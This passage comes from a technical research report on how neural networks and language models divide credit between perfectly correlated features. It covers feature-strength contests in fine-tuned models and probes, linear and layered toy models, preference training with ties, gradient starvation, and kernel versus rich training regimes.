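They compared two main kinds of classifier. Fine-tuning continued the training of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, until it gave the right label for each passage. The probes were linear classifiers trained on the unmodified model's activations. To measure a contest between features A and B, the researchers took the log-odds in favour of the answer that A implied and averaged them over the two kinds of conflict case. They then looked for a single strength *s* for each feature such that

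average log-odds in favour of A ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

These strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. To test them, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. The predictions were correct for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probes. If feature A beat feature B and B beat C, then A also beat C at least 98 per cent of the time with either method.

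Leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" and so on) and the language of the passage were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone training a detector for such behaviour. If all the examples of lying in the training data share a quirk of style, the detector will probably learn the style. Fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features in a model with 27 billion parameters, but only harmfulness improved substantially.

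The rankings carried over well to four other language models, almost perfectly for probes and somewhat less so for fine-tuning. But the two methods agreed only moderately, so a feature's strength depends partly on the training method.

In some cases, which feature the model learned also depended on which diagonal supplied the training data. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was switched. A single number per feature cannot account for this reversal, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation for it.

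An earlier round with 21 of the features tested whether which feature prevailed depended on asking the model to name a category. The researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance by answering one kind cheerfully and the other gloomily. When one feature was clearly stronger, it also determined the new behaviour.

A person designed the experiments and wrote up the results, but AI systems did most of the rest, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80 per cent, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The main concern is the generated passages, which they checked only in samples. The broad ranking deserves more confidence than the individual exceptions because several models and methods support it.

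### How decisive the winners were

The study shows that one feature consistently wins when the two conflict, but not that the model relies on it alone, and the study's formula suggests a mix. Suppose the stronger feature has a strength of 12. If the model relied only on that feature, its confidence on conflict cases would be the same whether the weaker feature had a strength of 8 or 2. The formula instead predicts a margin of 4 nats when the weaker feature's strength is 8 and 10 nats when it is 2, and such predictions were usually good. The weaker feature therefore seems to reduce the margin.

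This is unsurprising for a probe, because a linear classifier can easily give weight to both features. A fine-tuned model might also use both, or a strong competing feature might interfere with learning the winning one without affecting the finished model's predictions. Shuffling the losing feature and comparing the scores would distinguish these two explanations.

About 40 per cent of the fine-tuning runs collapsed when the two features had nearly the same strength, which is where the even-mix argument should hold best. The collapsed models gave the same confident answer to almost every passage and were right only as often as chance, so they were using neither feature and had not learned the task. They also weren't following a logical rule such as "A if red or round", which would have classified all the training examples correctly.

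In some of the other near ties, training again on the same data could change which feature the model followed. Logical rules were probably uncommon across the study, because they would produce strongly opposed margins in the two conflict cells, and the typical gap between the cells was only 1.3 nats.

The researchers also made the losing feature more pronounced in the text, for example by making every sentence of a passage false instead of including a single lie. This shifted fine-tuned models towards the losing feature by an average of 3.7 nats, and probes by only 0.22 nats. In fine-tuned models, it reversed 58 per cent of the near ties but not the decisive contests, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

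### Naming the feature and adding examples

Because the labels fit both features, the researchers tried telling the model which one to use. They added an instruction to the training prompt, such as to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, but models relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. The larger model responded to instructions even for difficult features such as lying. The instruction had little effect on the probes because it barely changed how the model represented the passage itself.

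The instruction leaves the perfect correlation in place, but it changes which solution training reaches by giving the model information that the labels don't contain. This works only because a language model can already connect the words of the instruction with the property they describe, which a classifier starting from random weights cannot do.

Counterexamples break the correlation. The researchers added both kinds of passage in which the two features conflict, and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data.

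They also tried adding all of one conflict cell to the training data and holding out the other for testing. For nearly every pair, this moved the classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature. In 69 per cent of cases, the classifier also gave the right answers in the held-out cell. The method failed systematically once the original difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying. When the stronger feature was leetspeak, the extra cell made hardly any difference.

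The colour-and-shape grid shows what such a failure could mean. Suppose shape is the weaker feature and the researchers add red squares with the label B. Only two of the four rules still fit the training data, "follow shape" and "A only if red and round". They differ on blue circles, which the first rule labels A and the second labels B. A classifier that fits the training data but wrongly labels blue circles B has therefore learned the second rule, which depends on both features. In such a case, the extra examples have turned a model that followed the proxy into one that follows a mix of the proxy and the intended goal, rather than the intended goal alone.

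## When training does split the credit between two features

The Waterbirds classifier based its decisions about equally on the bird and the background, much as the even-mix argument predicts. A model with only two weights shows how such a split can arise and how uneven it can be.

### Two features and two weights

Let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1, and let two features match it on every training example, but on different scales:

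*x*₁ = *a·y* and *x*₂ = *b·y*.

The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. On a training example the prediction equals *s·y*, where *s* = *aw*₁ + *bw*₂, so the loss is ½(1 − *s*)², which is zero whenever *s* = 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the weights (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero loss, as does every other point on the line through them.

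Gradient descent has to end somewhere on that line. Each step changes *w*₁ in proportion to *a*(1 − *s*) and *w*₂ in proportion to *b*(1 − *s*). Both changes contain the same error, 1 − *s*, so their ratio is always *a* to *b*. If the weights start at zero, they keep this ratio throughout training. These are the first steps for *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, with a step size of 0.1:

| Step | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Prediction when *y* = +1 |
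|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

In general, the weights end at *a*/(*a*² + *b*²) and *b*/(*a*² + *b*²). A feature contributes its weight times its value, so the two shares of the prediction are

*a*²/(*a*² + *b*²) and *b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

Equal scales split the credit 50/50, while *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 split it 80/20. When the first feature points to +1 and the second to −1, the 80/20 model outputs 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. It follows the first feature on every conflict case, as the 60/40 network followed colour.

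The scales enter as squares because training gives a larger feature a larger weight, which is then multiplied by the feature's larger value. The split therefore depends on scale, which has nothing to do with how well a feature predicts the label. Recording a length in half-metres instead of metres doubles its values and quadruples that feature's share relative to the other's.

The starting weights also affect how the credit is split. Training never moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions, because the loss is flat there. A model that starts at (0.5, 0) already predicts every label correctly and stays where it is, with all the credit on the first feature. Small random starting weights shift the final split only slightly.

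### Squared and absolute penalties

Of all the weights that fit the data, the ones that gradient descent reaches from zero have the smallest sum of squares. Geometrically, they are the point on the line of solutions closest to the origin. A different measure of size would select a different point:

| Weights | First feature's share | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
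| (0.4, 0.2) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| (0.25, 0.5) | 50% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The squared measure adds almost no penalty for the first small amount of weight on a feature, and more for each further amount. Moving a little weight from a heavily used feature to an unused one therefore always reduces the total penalty. The absolute measure penalizes every unit of weight equally, and the larger feature contributes more to the prediction per unit, so the solution with the smallest penalty uses that feature alone.

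The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of absolute weights. In *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie (2005) observed that it tends to select one variable from a group of highly correlated ones, and that the choice is arbitrary. Their alternative, the elastic net, adds a penalty on the squared weights, which gives two identical variables identical weights. Two linear models trained on the same perfectly correlated data can therefore differ in whether they mix the features, solely because their penalties measure the size of the weights differently.

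With the usual classification loss, the weights keep growing, but each step in the two-feature example still changes them in the ratio *a* to *b*, so the shares stay the same. The result is also the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the training examples are at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). A boundary that uses only the first feature is 2 units from each example, one that uses only the second is 1 unit away, and the maximum-margin boundary, which uses both, is √5 (about 2.24) units away.

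Any feature that separates the classes adds some distance between them, so a maximum-margin classifier uses every such feature. With 50 features of equal size, the distance is about seven times what a single feature provides. The networks in the LMS-5 experiment did not use 49 perfectly predictive features, so training did not simply maximize the margin in the input.

### The same rule in animal learning

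Psychologists arrived at nearly the same arithmetic when they studied how animals learn from several signals at once. Suppose a light and a tone always come on together, just before a shock. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, each trial changes the strength of the animal's association with a cue by

learning rate × salience of the cue × (strength the outcome supports − total strength of all cues present).

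The term in brackets is an error shared by the cues, like 1 − *s* above. Two equally salient cues each end up with half the total strength. If the light is four times as salient as the tone, the light ends up with 80 per cent of the total, because salience has the same role as the squared scale.

The rule also covers animals that have already learned to expect the shock from the light alone. When the tone is added, the error is already close to zero, so the animal learns little about the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. It corresponds to starting the two-weight model at (0.5, 0), and it shows that a rule that splits credit between new cues can still give almost all of it to a cue learned earlier.

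### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

A linear probe on a language model's activations is another model of this type, with thousands of weights instead of two. Suppose that each feature shifts the activations from a baseline *m* by a fixed vector. Feature A shifts them by *u* when it is present in a passage and by −*u* when it is absent. Feature B does the same with *v*.

If A and B always occur together in training, the average activation is *m* + *u* + *v* for one class and *m* − *u* − *v* for the other. A simple probe measures how far a passage lies along the line between these averages, so its weights point in the direction *u* + *v*. Now take a conflict case with A but not B. Its activation is *m* + *u* − *v*, and its score, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

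(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|².

The cross terms *u·v* cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations further, by a margin that grows with the difference between the squared lengths of the two shifts. With perpendicular shifts of lengths 2 and 1, the conflict score is 3 and the training score is 5, which gives a ratio of 0.6, the same as in the two-weight example.

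This explains why a single strength per feature predicted the probes' margins so well in the comparison of 37 text features. If a feature's strength is proportional to its squared length, the margin is a difference between two strengths. The comparison supports this, because the size of a feature's average activation difference described its strength in probes well, even for unusual features such as leetspeak and text in capitals.

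Reversing the correlation doesn't change the score. If A always occurs without B in training, the probe points along *u* − *v*, and a test passage with both features scores (*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*), the same as with the original pairing. This algebra can't reproduce the behavior of the fine-tuned models that learned mood with one pairing and confidence with the other. Such switches occurred almost exclusively with fine-tuning.

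Real probes only approximate this, because features don't shift activations by exactly the same vector in every passage, and activations vary more in some directions than in others. A probe that corrects for this uneven variation measures length relative to it, and the cross terms still cancel.

### Preference training with near-perfect correlations

The most developed analysis of shared credit in language models concerns preference training, which uses pairs of responses with the better one labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these labels, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

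In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, an ICML paper, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when preferred responses also tend to be longer, more polite or more agreeable. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in training. In this report's terms, the causal features are the intended goal and the spurious ones are proxies.

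Their theory assumes that the model's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, so training can change the weights but not the features. For each pair, only the difference between the winner's features and the loser's matters. The usual loss then becomes ordinary logistic regression on these differences, for DPO and for RLHF's reward model alike. They also assume that training changes the weights so little that the scaled score differences stay well below 1. The best change in the weights, θ, then satisfies

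Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average difference between winner and loser, Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

Moya and colleagues use this equation to prove that the best weights "generically" include nonzero spurious ones, even with unlimited data. Winners may have more of a spurious feature on average, so training increases that feature's weight from the first step. The spurious feature may also correlate with a causal one, so it gets some of the causal feature's credit. When the spurious features later stop tracking quality, more training data reduces the error from limited samples but not the error from the spurious weights.

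Their proof requires an invertible Σ, which rules out perfect correlation. If two features always differ by exactly *a* and *b*, the equation has a line of solutions like the one above, and the starting weights decide the split. This happens in a small example in the paper's appendix, where every comparison that involves one causal feature also involves the spurious feature by the same amount. The trained reward model gave the spurious feature nonzero weight no matter how many samples it was trained on. Gradient descent starting from zero should split the joint weight equally between the two features.

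"Generically" also leaves out an ordinary case. Suppose annotators choose at random but favour the better response, with log-odds proportional to the difference in quality (the Bradley–Terry model), and spurious features don't influence them. The true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature, then minimise expected loss. An unrestricted linear model would learn these weights from unlimited data, because pairs in which the features disagree show which one matters.

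Moya and colleagues ran linear models on data of this kind. The spurious weights overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Another set of their linear experiments is harder to explain. Labels again depended only on the causal features, but accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off just below chance as the data grew to 50,000 pairs. The listed settings include a cap on the size of the weights. Like a squared penalty, a cap can preserve some sharing of credit between the features, but it may not explain accuracy that low.

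Near-perfect correlation can look like perfect correlation for much of training. With a squared loss and two features of equal variance whose correlation is 0.99, gradient descent learns their sum about 199 times faster than it shifts weight from one to the other (the ratio of 1.99 to 0.01). A short training run therefore splits the credit between them and ends long before it can learn from the rare cases where they disagree.

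### A small network and a choice of hotels

Moya and colleagues next trained a small neural network to compare items by a hidden quality. Each item had ten causal features that tracked quality with some noise, ten spurious features with a correlation setting of 0.9, and one further shortcut number that tracked quality much more closely. A fixed random network scrambled all of these together, so the trained network could not read any feature directly.

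When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the network was right about 25 per cent of the time, and this stayed roughly flat as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Accuracy so far below chance means the spurious features decided most comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the causal features had any influence.

The experiment with a language model gives better evidence of a mix. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to choose between two hotels for a described traveller. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also mentioned irrelevant details such as the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In training, these details correlated with quality at 0.99. The model saw 5,000 pairs once, and training changed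 only a small set of added weights. The researchers then kept, removed or reversed the correlation in test pairs:

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ties, weak contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% ties, strong contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The first row shows the results we would expect from a hybrid. A model that used only the irrelevant details would get almost every reversed pair wrong, and one that ignored them should do about as well in all three tests. The model without ties scored in between and still chose the better hotel in most reversed pairs. It probably already associated low prices and good ratings with a sensible choice before this training. The causal features may also have received some credit because the correlation was not quite perfect.

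### Why ties reduce the spurious weight

Each tie in the table is a pair of responses that are about equally good but differ in spurious features. The training program randomly labels one response the winner and otherwise treats the pair like any other.

A randomly labelled pair still trains the model to score both responses equally, because disagreeing with the label raises the loss more than agreeing with it lowers the loss. With equal scores, the loss is about 0.69 whichever response is labelled better. If the model scores one response 2 nats higher, the loss falls to 0.13 when the label agrees and rises to 2.13 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.13. The causal features are equal within the pair, so only changes to the spurious weights can shrink the score difference.

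In the two-weight example, suppose the first feature is the intended one. A tie adds an example in which only the second feature differs and the correct prediction is zero, which requires *w*₂ = 0. The only perfect solution left on the line is (0.5, 0), so the weight on the intended feature rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Moya and colleagues saw something similar in their linear models, where ties moved the causal weights towards the values they would have had without the spurious features.

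Their theorem on ties needs one further assumption, which is that adding them doesn't strengthen the pull towards spurious features in some indirect way. In a simple version, with ordinary pairs making up a fraction *p* of the data and ties having *r* times their spurious variance, the remaining spurious weight is at most

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

of its former size. With *r* = 5, 10 per cent ties would leave at most 64 per cent of the weight, and 30 per cent ties at most 32 per cent. The linear experiments matched this curve.

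In the small network, turning a quarter of the pairs into ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25 to 70 per cent, given enough data. In a separate series of hotel experiments, accuracy rose by 11.4 points when 10 per cent of the pairs were ties and by 22.3 points when half were. These ties were only approximate, so exact equality isn't essential.

In the hotel results, the model with strong-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. This is odd because any remaining preference for large lobbies and new buildings should have hurt it more in the reversed test. The ties may have pushed the weights on some of these features slightly below zero, or the two sets of test pairs may differ in difficulty.

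Not every tie helps. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses, and a stronger effect the more their scores differ. With several spurious features, a tie can even increase overall reliance on them, because the model readjusts its other weights. Choosing ties by their predicted effect reduced this reliance by a similar amount with fewer ties than choosing at random.

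Like counterexamples, ties work by adding information, and someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reader considers a judge who can see only whether a response looks good after careful inspection. Responses that tie on this measure can still differ in how good they look at a glance, so training on them reduces the model's reliance on first impressions. It can't correct mistakes that the judge makes even after careful inspection, and a reply from the post's side accepts this limit.

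### When fine-tuning is likely to share credit

A pretrained model resembles the two-weight example when it already represents both features in a form that a weighted sum can use and further training changes how much it relies on them more than how it computes them. The Waterbirds classifier probably met the first condition. The hotel experiment plausibly met both, because it trained only a small set of weights in a single pass over the data.

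Even when training splits the credit between two features, it should rarely split it equally. If one feature shifts the relevant activations three times as far as the other, it receives 90 per cent of the credit.

The linear account fits less well when all of a model's weights are trained. Among the 37 text features, the activation difference averaged over a passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a feature's strength in fine-tuned models. The correlation was 0.85 when the difference was measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Much of what decides which feature wins is therefore already present before fine-tuning, at the point where the model uses it. In an earlier round with 21 of the features, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning favored the same feature in clearly separated pairs, so a preference loss does not by itself make a model more likely to split credit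 between two features.

The fine-tuned models differ most clearly from a linear model when two features are almost equally strong. A linear model would give the features similar credit and be unsure about cases where they conflict, whereas the fine-tuned models often collapsed or switched features between runs. A network that has to build its detectors from scratch differs even more from the two-weight example, because its layers strengthen one another as they learn, so one feature's small lead can grow.

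## How layered networks turn a small lead into a full win

In the two-weight model, a feature twice as large as the other received 80 per cent of the credit, but in the networks that Shah and colleagues trained on LMS-5, the simplest feature received all of it. Two effects together can explain much of that gap. Features that predict the same label reduce the same error, so learning one leaves less error to drive the learning of the others. In a network with several layers, a feature's current strength also affects how fast it grows.

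### How the faster feature uses up the error

Suppose a network learns to sort red circles from blue squares with the usual classification loss. On a class A picture, the gradient pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to A. At the start *p* is about one half, so the push on both the colour and shape detectors contains a factor of 0.5. If colour is quicker to learn and brings the score to 4 nats, *p* rises to 98.2 per cent and the factor falls to 0.018 for both detectors. At 10 nats it is below 0.00005. Shape still predicts the label perfectly, but almost no error remains to drive further learning about it.

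This effect is called gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrates the effect with two curved, interlocking classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap for a straight line, the network separated the classes using only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard penalties did not restore the curved boundary.

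Their formal definition compares trained networks. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the data and *z*ⱼ* the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0,

so that a stronger feature *i* leaves the network with a weaker response to *j*. In the two-weight model, too, the second feature's share shrinks as the first feature's scale grows, but it never reaches zero. Starvation is therefore a matter of degree, and it does not by itself produce exclusive reliance.

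Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem also covers a different case from the colour-and-shape grid. It concerns a very wide network whose internal features hardly change during training, and two features of unequal strength that are each useful mainly for their own examples, with a slight overlap. In the grid, both features are useful for every example. By the paper's definition, two linear features that always occur together would even count as one. The proof supports the mechanism but doesn't show what happens with a perfectly correlated pair.

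In one experiment, the researchers tested the mechanism by limiting how far the faster feature could reduce the error. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, and trained networks on coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. Test accuracy rose from 23.7 per cent to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network that saw only grey digits. When the digits were removed, networks trained with either penalty still followed colour, so the new penalty had produced a mix in which shape usually prevailed. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the training settings using the test pictures.

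### Two layers: growth in proportion to size

Now suppose each feature reaches the output through its own hidden unit, so its signal passes through two weights in a row. The feature's effective weight is the product of the two, so gradient descent changes each in proportion to the other. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and we can write both as *u* and the effective weight as *w* = *u*².

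The features are still *x*₁ = *a·y* and *x*₂ = *b·y*, and the loss is still ½(1 − *s*)², where *s* is now *au*₁² + *bu*₂². With very small steps,

*u*₁ grows at the rate 2*a*(1 − *s*)*u*₁, and *u*₂ at the rate 2*b*(1 − *s*)*u*₂.

The shared error 1 − *s* is the same as in the linear model. What is new is the factor *u* at the end of each rate, which makes the weights grow like savings at compound interest. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the percentage growth of *u*₁ is always twice that of *u*₂. By the time *w*₂ has grown by a factor of *g*, *w*₁ has grown by a factor of *g*². If both effective weights start at *w*₀, training ends when

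2*w*₀*g*² + *w*₀*g* = 1.

For *w*₀ = 0.1, the solution is *g* = 2. The first weight quadruples to 0.4 and the second doubles to 0.2, which gives shares of 80 and 20 per cent. The linear model reached the same weights from zero, but the match is a coincidence of this starting value. For *w*₀ = 0.0001, *g* is about 70.5. The first weight grows almost 5,000-fold to 0.496, while the second grows 70-fold to only 0.007.

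| Starting value of both weights | Final *w*₁ | Final *w*₂ | Shares of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 80 / 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.466 | 0.068 | 93.2 / 6.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.496 | 0.0070 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.0007 | 99.93 / 0.07 |

Every row uses the same features and labels. Smaller starting weights have more time to compound before the error nears zero, so the same twofold advantage has a larger effect. Each hundredfold reduction in the starting weights cuts the weaker feature's share about tenfold, though never to zero.

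A smaller difference in scale has much less effect, though two layers still magnify it. With scales of 1.1 and 1 and starting weights of 0.0001, the shares are 71 and 29 per cent. With equal scales, the two weights grow by the same factor and keep their starting ratio. Equal starts give 50/50, and if the *u*s start at 0.011 and 0.010, the shares are 55 and 45 per cent throughout.

### Three layers: a head start decides

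With three weights in succession, the effective weight is *u*³. If both features have a scale of 1, each *u* grows at the rate 3*u*²(1 − *s*). A *u* that is 10 per cent larger grows 21 per cent faster, so the ratio of the larger *u* to the smaller keeps rising.

For both features, 1/*u* falls at the rate 3(1 − *s*), so the difference between the two reciprocals never changes. Starting values of 0.011 and 0.010 have reciprocals of 90.9 and 100, which differ by 9.1. When the leading *u* reaches 0.5, its reciprocal is 2, so the other reciprocal is 11.1 and the other *u* is 0.09. Training ends when the cubes add up to 1. The leading *u* is then just below 1 and the other is about 0.099, so their cubes are 0.999 and 0.001.

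| Starting values of *u* | Head start | Shares of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.010 | none | 50 / 50 |
| 0.0101 and 0.010 | 1% | 88 / 12 |
| 0.011 and 0.010 | 10% | 99.9 / 0.1 |
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 10% | 87 / 13 |

Weights that start exactly equal stay equal, but this even split is unstable because any difference between them grows. The last row shows that the size of the starting weights matters here too. With weights ten times as large, the error falls to almost zero before the leader has pulled far ahead.

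This may explain why different training runs can favor different features. If two features are equally easy to learn and the starting weights are random, chance decides which one leads, and the later layers turn that lead into a clear win. This explanation would fit the near ties among the 37 text features, where a second training run could reverse the outcome. But a real network has many paths from each feature to the output, so chance differences between paths may partly average out.

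### Kernel and rich regimes

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyse a slightly more general version of these models. They give every feature a second path with the opposite sign, so a network can start with large weights and still output zero. Changing the size of the starting weights then gradually changes which solution the network learns.

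When the starting weights are very large, the network is in the kernel regime. Its weights barely change relative to their size, and it behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features. It reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which for scales of 2 and 1 is the 80/20 split. As the starting weights approach zero, the network enters the rich regime and reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which gives all the credit to the larger feature. Squared and absolute penalties produce these same outcomes in linear models, but here the loss contains no penalty.

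Depth makes the rich regime easier to reach. Woodworth and colleagues show that, for some problems, a two-layer model comes close to the limit only with exponentially small starting weights, while a three-layer model needs only polynomially small ones. In the example with scales of 2 and 1, if both effective weights start at one millionth, the weaker feature ends with 0.07 per cent of the credit in the two-layer model and less than 0.001 per cent in the three-layer model.

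It is less clear where ordinary networks fall in this range. In experiments with deeper nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights put the networks at the edge of the kernel regime. Greater width can also push a network towards that regime. Practical training may therefore only partly approach the near-total wins in the tables.

Sometimes designers want the credit to be concentrated. When only a few of many inputs determine the label, a model in the rich regime can find them from far fewer examples than one in the kernel regime, which spreads its weight over inputs that match the label by accident.

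Small starting weights also make a network learn in stages. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. A network that starts nearby learns almost nothing for a while, and then the loss drops sharply as the first feature grows. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, this repeats, and the network becomes more complex with each drop. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs exist for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but describing the full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds that noise from finite training steps can erase some of the influence of the starting weights that calculations with infinitely small steps preserve.

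A network that learns features one at a time can still learn more than one. After the first drop in loss, a second feature grows if it can reduce error that the first left behind. But if the two features are perfectly correlated, the first may leave no error for the second to reduce.

### What the proofs cover

Theorem 1 in the paper by Shah and colleagues is about a nonlinear network. In its data set, one feature is linear and takes the values −1 and +1. A second feature has three bands, at −1, 0 and +1, with one class in the middle band and the other in the outer two. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example. The remaining coordinates are noise.

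The network has one hidden layer and very small random starting weights. Training adjusts only the weights from the input to the hidden units. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the score for the correct class reaches 1. By the theorem, a network trained on enough examples for a fixed number of steps is almost always right on new data. Its weights on the three-band feature have hardly moved from where they started, and those on the linear feature are roughly √*d* times as large, where *d* is the number of input coordinates.

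The linear feature wins because it has a clear signal from the start of training. If the outer bands are equally common, the three-band feature averages zero in both classes, so early training gives its weights no consistent direction. With the theorem's final weights, the linear feature alone brings the score to about 1, where the hinge loss has almost no error left. This is a pure case of gradient starvation. However, because the second layer is fixed, the two layers cannot strengthen each other as they do in the *u*² model. The theorem also does not address two features that both have an early signal.

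Morwani and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of data, in which the features vary independently within each class. Exactly one feature, the linear one, must separate the classes with a single cut and a wide enough gap. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer in the rich regime, they prove that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, only two kinds of hidden unit remain, and both respond only to the linear feature.

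The finished network in this theorem has the largest possible margin when the margin is measured relative to the size of its hidden units' weights, not as a distance in the input. Adding the other features would reduce the margin measured this way. A network can therefore maximize a margin and still ignore dozens of useful features, as the LMS-5 networks did. The paper also gives evidence of the same preference in the kernel regime on a more specialized data set, so large starting weights do not guarantee a balanced mix.

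Both theorems assume that a single linear boundary separates the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that assumption for networks with small starting weights. Early in training, when the outputs are still close to zero, the hidden units grow independently, each at a rate that depends on its direction. The units aligned with the fastest-growing direction soon become much larger than the rest, and smaller starting weights widen the gap. The number of directions that dominate depends on the data, not on the number of hidden units.

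If several directions tie for the fastest, a wide enough network keeps all of them, so an exact tie can leave it with more than one feature, as in the *u*² model. A single direction may also combine two recognizable features, so the theorem does not prove that one feature excludes another.

Tsoy and Konstantinov find that later training makes the concentration more extreme when the label depends on whether two features agree. This result relies on an assumption about a network with four hidden units, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks, and their tests on images that join digits to photographs support this.

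### Races that the intended solution wins

These calculations don't depend on which feature the designers wanted. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes a case in which the solution learned fastest is also the useful one. A network must convert inputs in several formats into outputs in several formats, but it trains on only some of the input-output combinations. It could learn a separate pathway for each combination or translate every format into a shared internal code. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared code works for combinations left out of training.

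The researchers study networks in which switches turn linear pathways on and off, which lets them derive the speed of learning. A weight shared by many combinations is updated by all of them, so it grows faster than a weight in a pathway that serves only one. The shared pathway therefore reduces the error before the others have developed. Once training covered about 40 per cent of the combinations, the networks reliably learned the shared solution and handled the remaining combinations without further training. Experiments with transformed digits and photographs gave a similar threshold. With large starting weights, the networks fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the new ones.

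The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, which was used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that strong and weak directions change by about the same amount. In the two-layer example with scales of 2 and 1, an optimizer that moved both *u*s at the same speed would end near 67/33 from any small starting value, so the compounding would disappear. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) repeated the task involving input and output formats. The network learned the shared code with ordinary gradient descent but memorized the training combinations with a simplified version of Muon.

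They also trained networks on handwritten digits that each contained one bright pixel whose position matched the digit, so both the digit and the pixel predicted the label. When the two conflicted, the network trained with gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the one trained with Muon on the same data did the reverse. Making the pixel brighter removed the advantage of gradient descent, because the pixel then became the stronger feature.

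### When two solutions grow side by side

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme, makes the main objection to the picture of a race. It argues that gradient descent makes whichever small improvement is easiest at each moment. So if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty that both break down into small pieces, the network should learn pieces of both.

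One test of this used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, both indicating the same one of ten labels. The patterns were chosen so that memorizing them was about as hard as learning to read the digits. The network learned both at similar rates, in separate modules whose scores it added.

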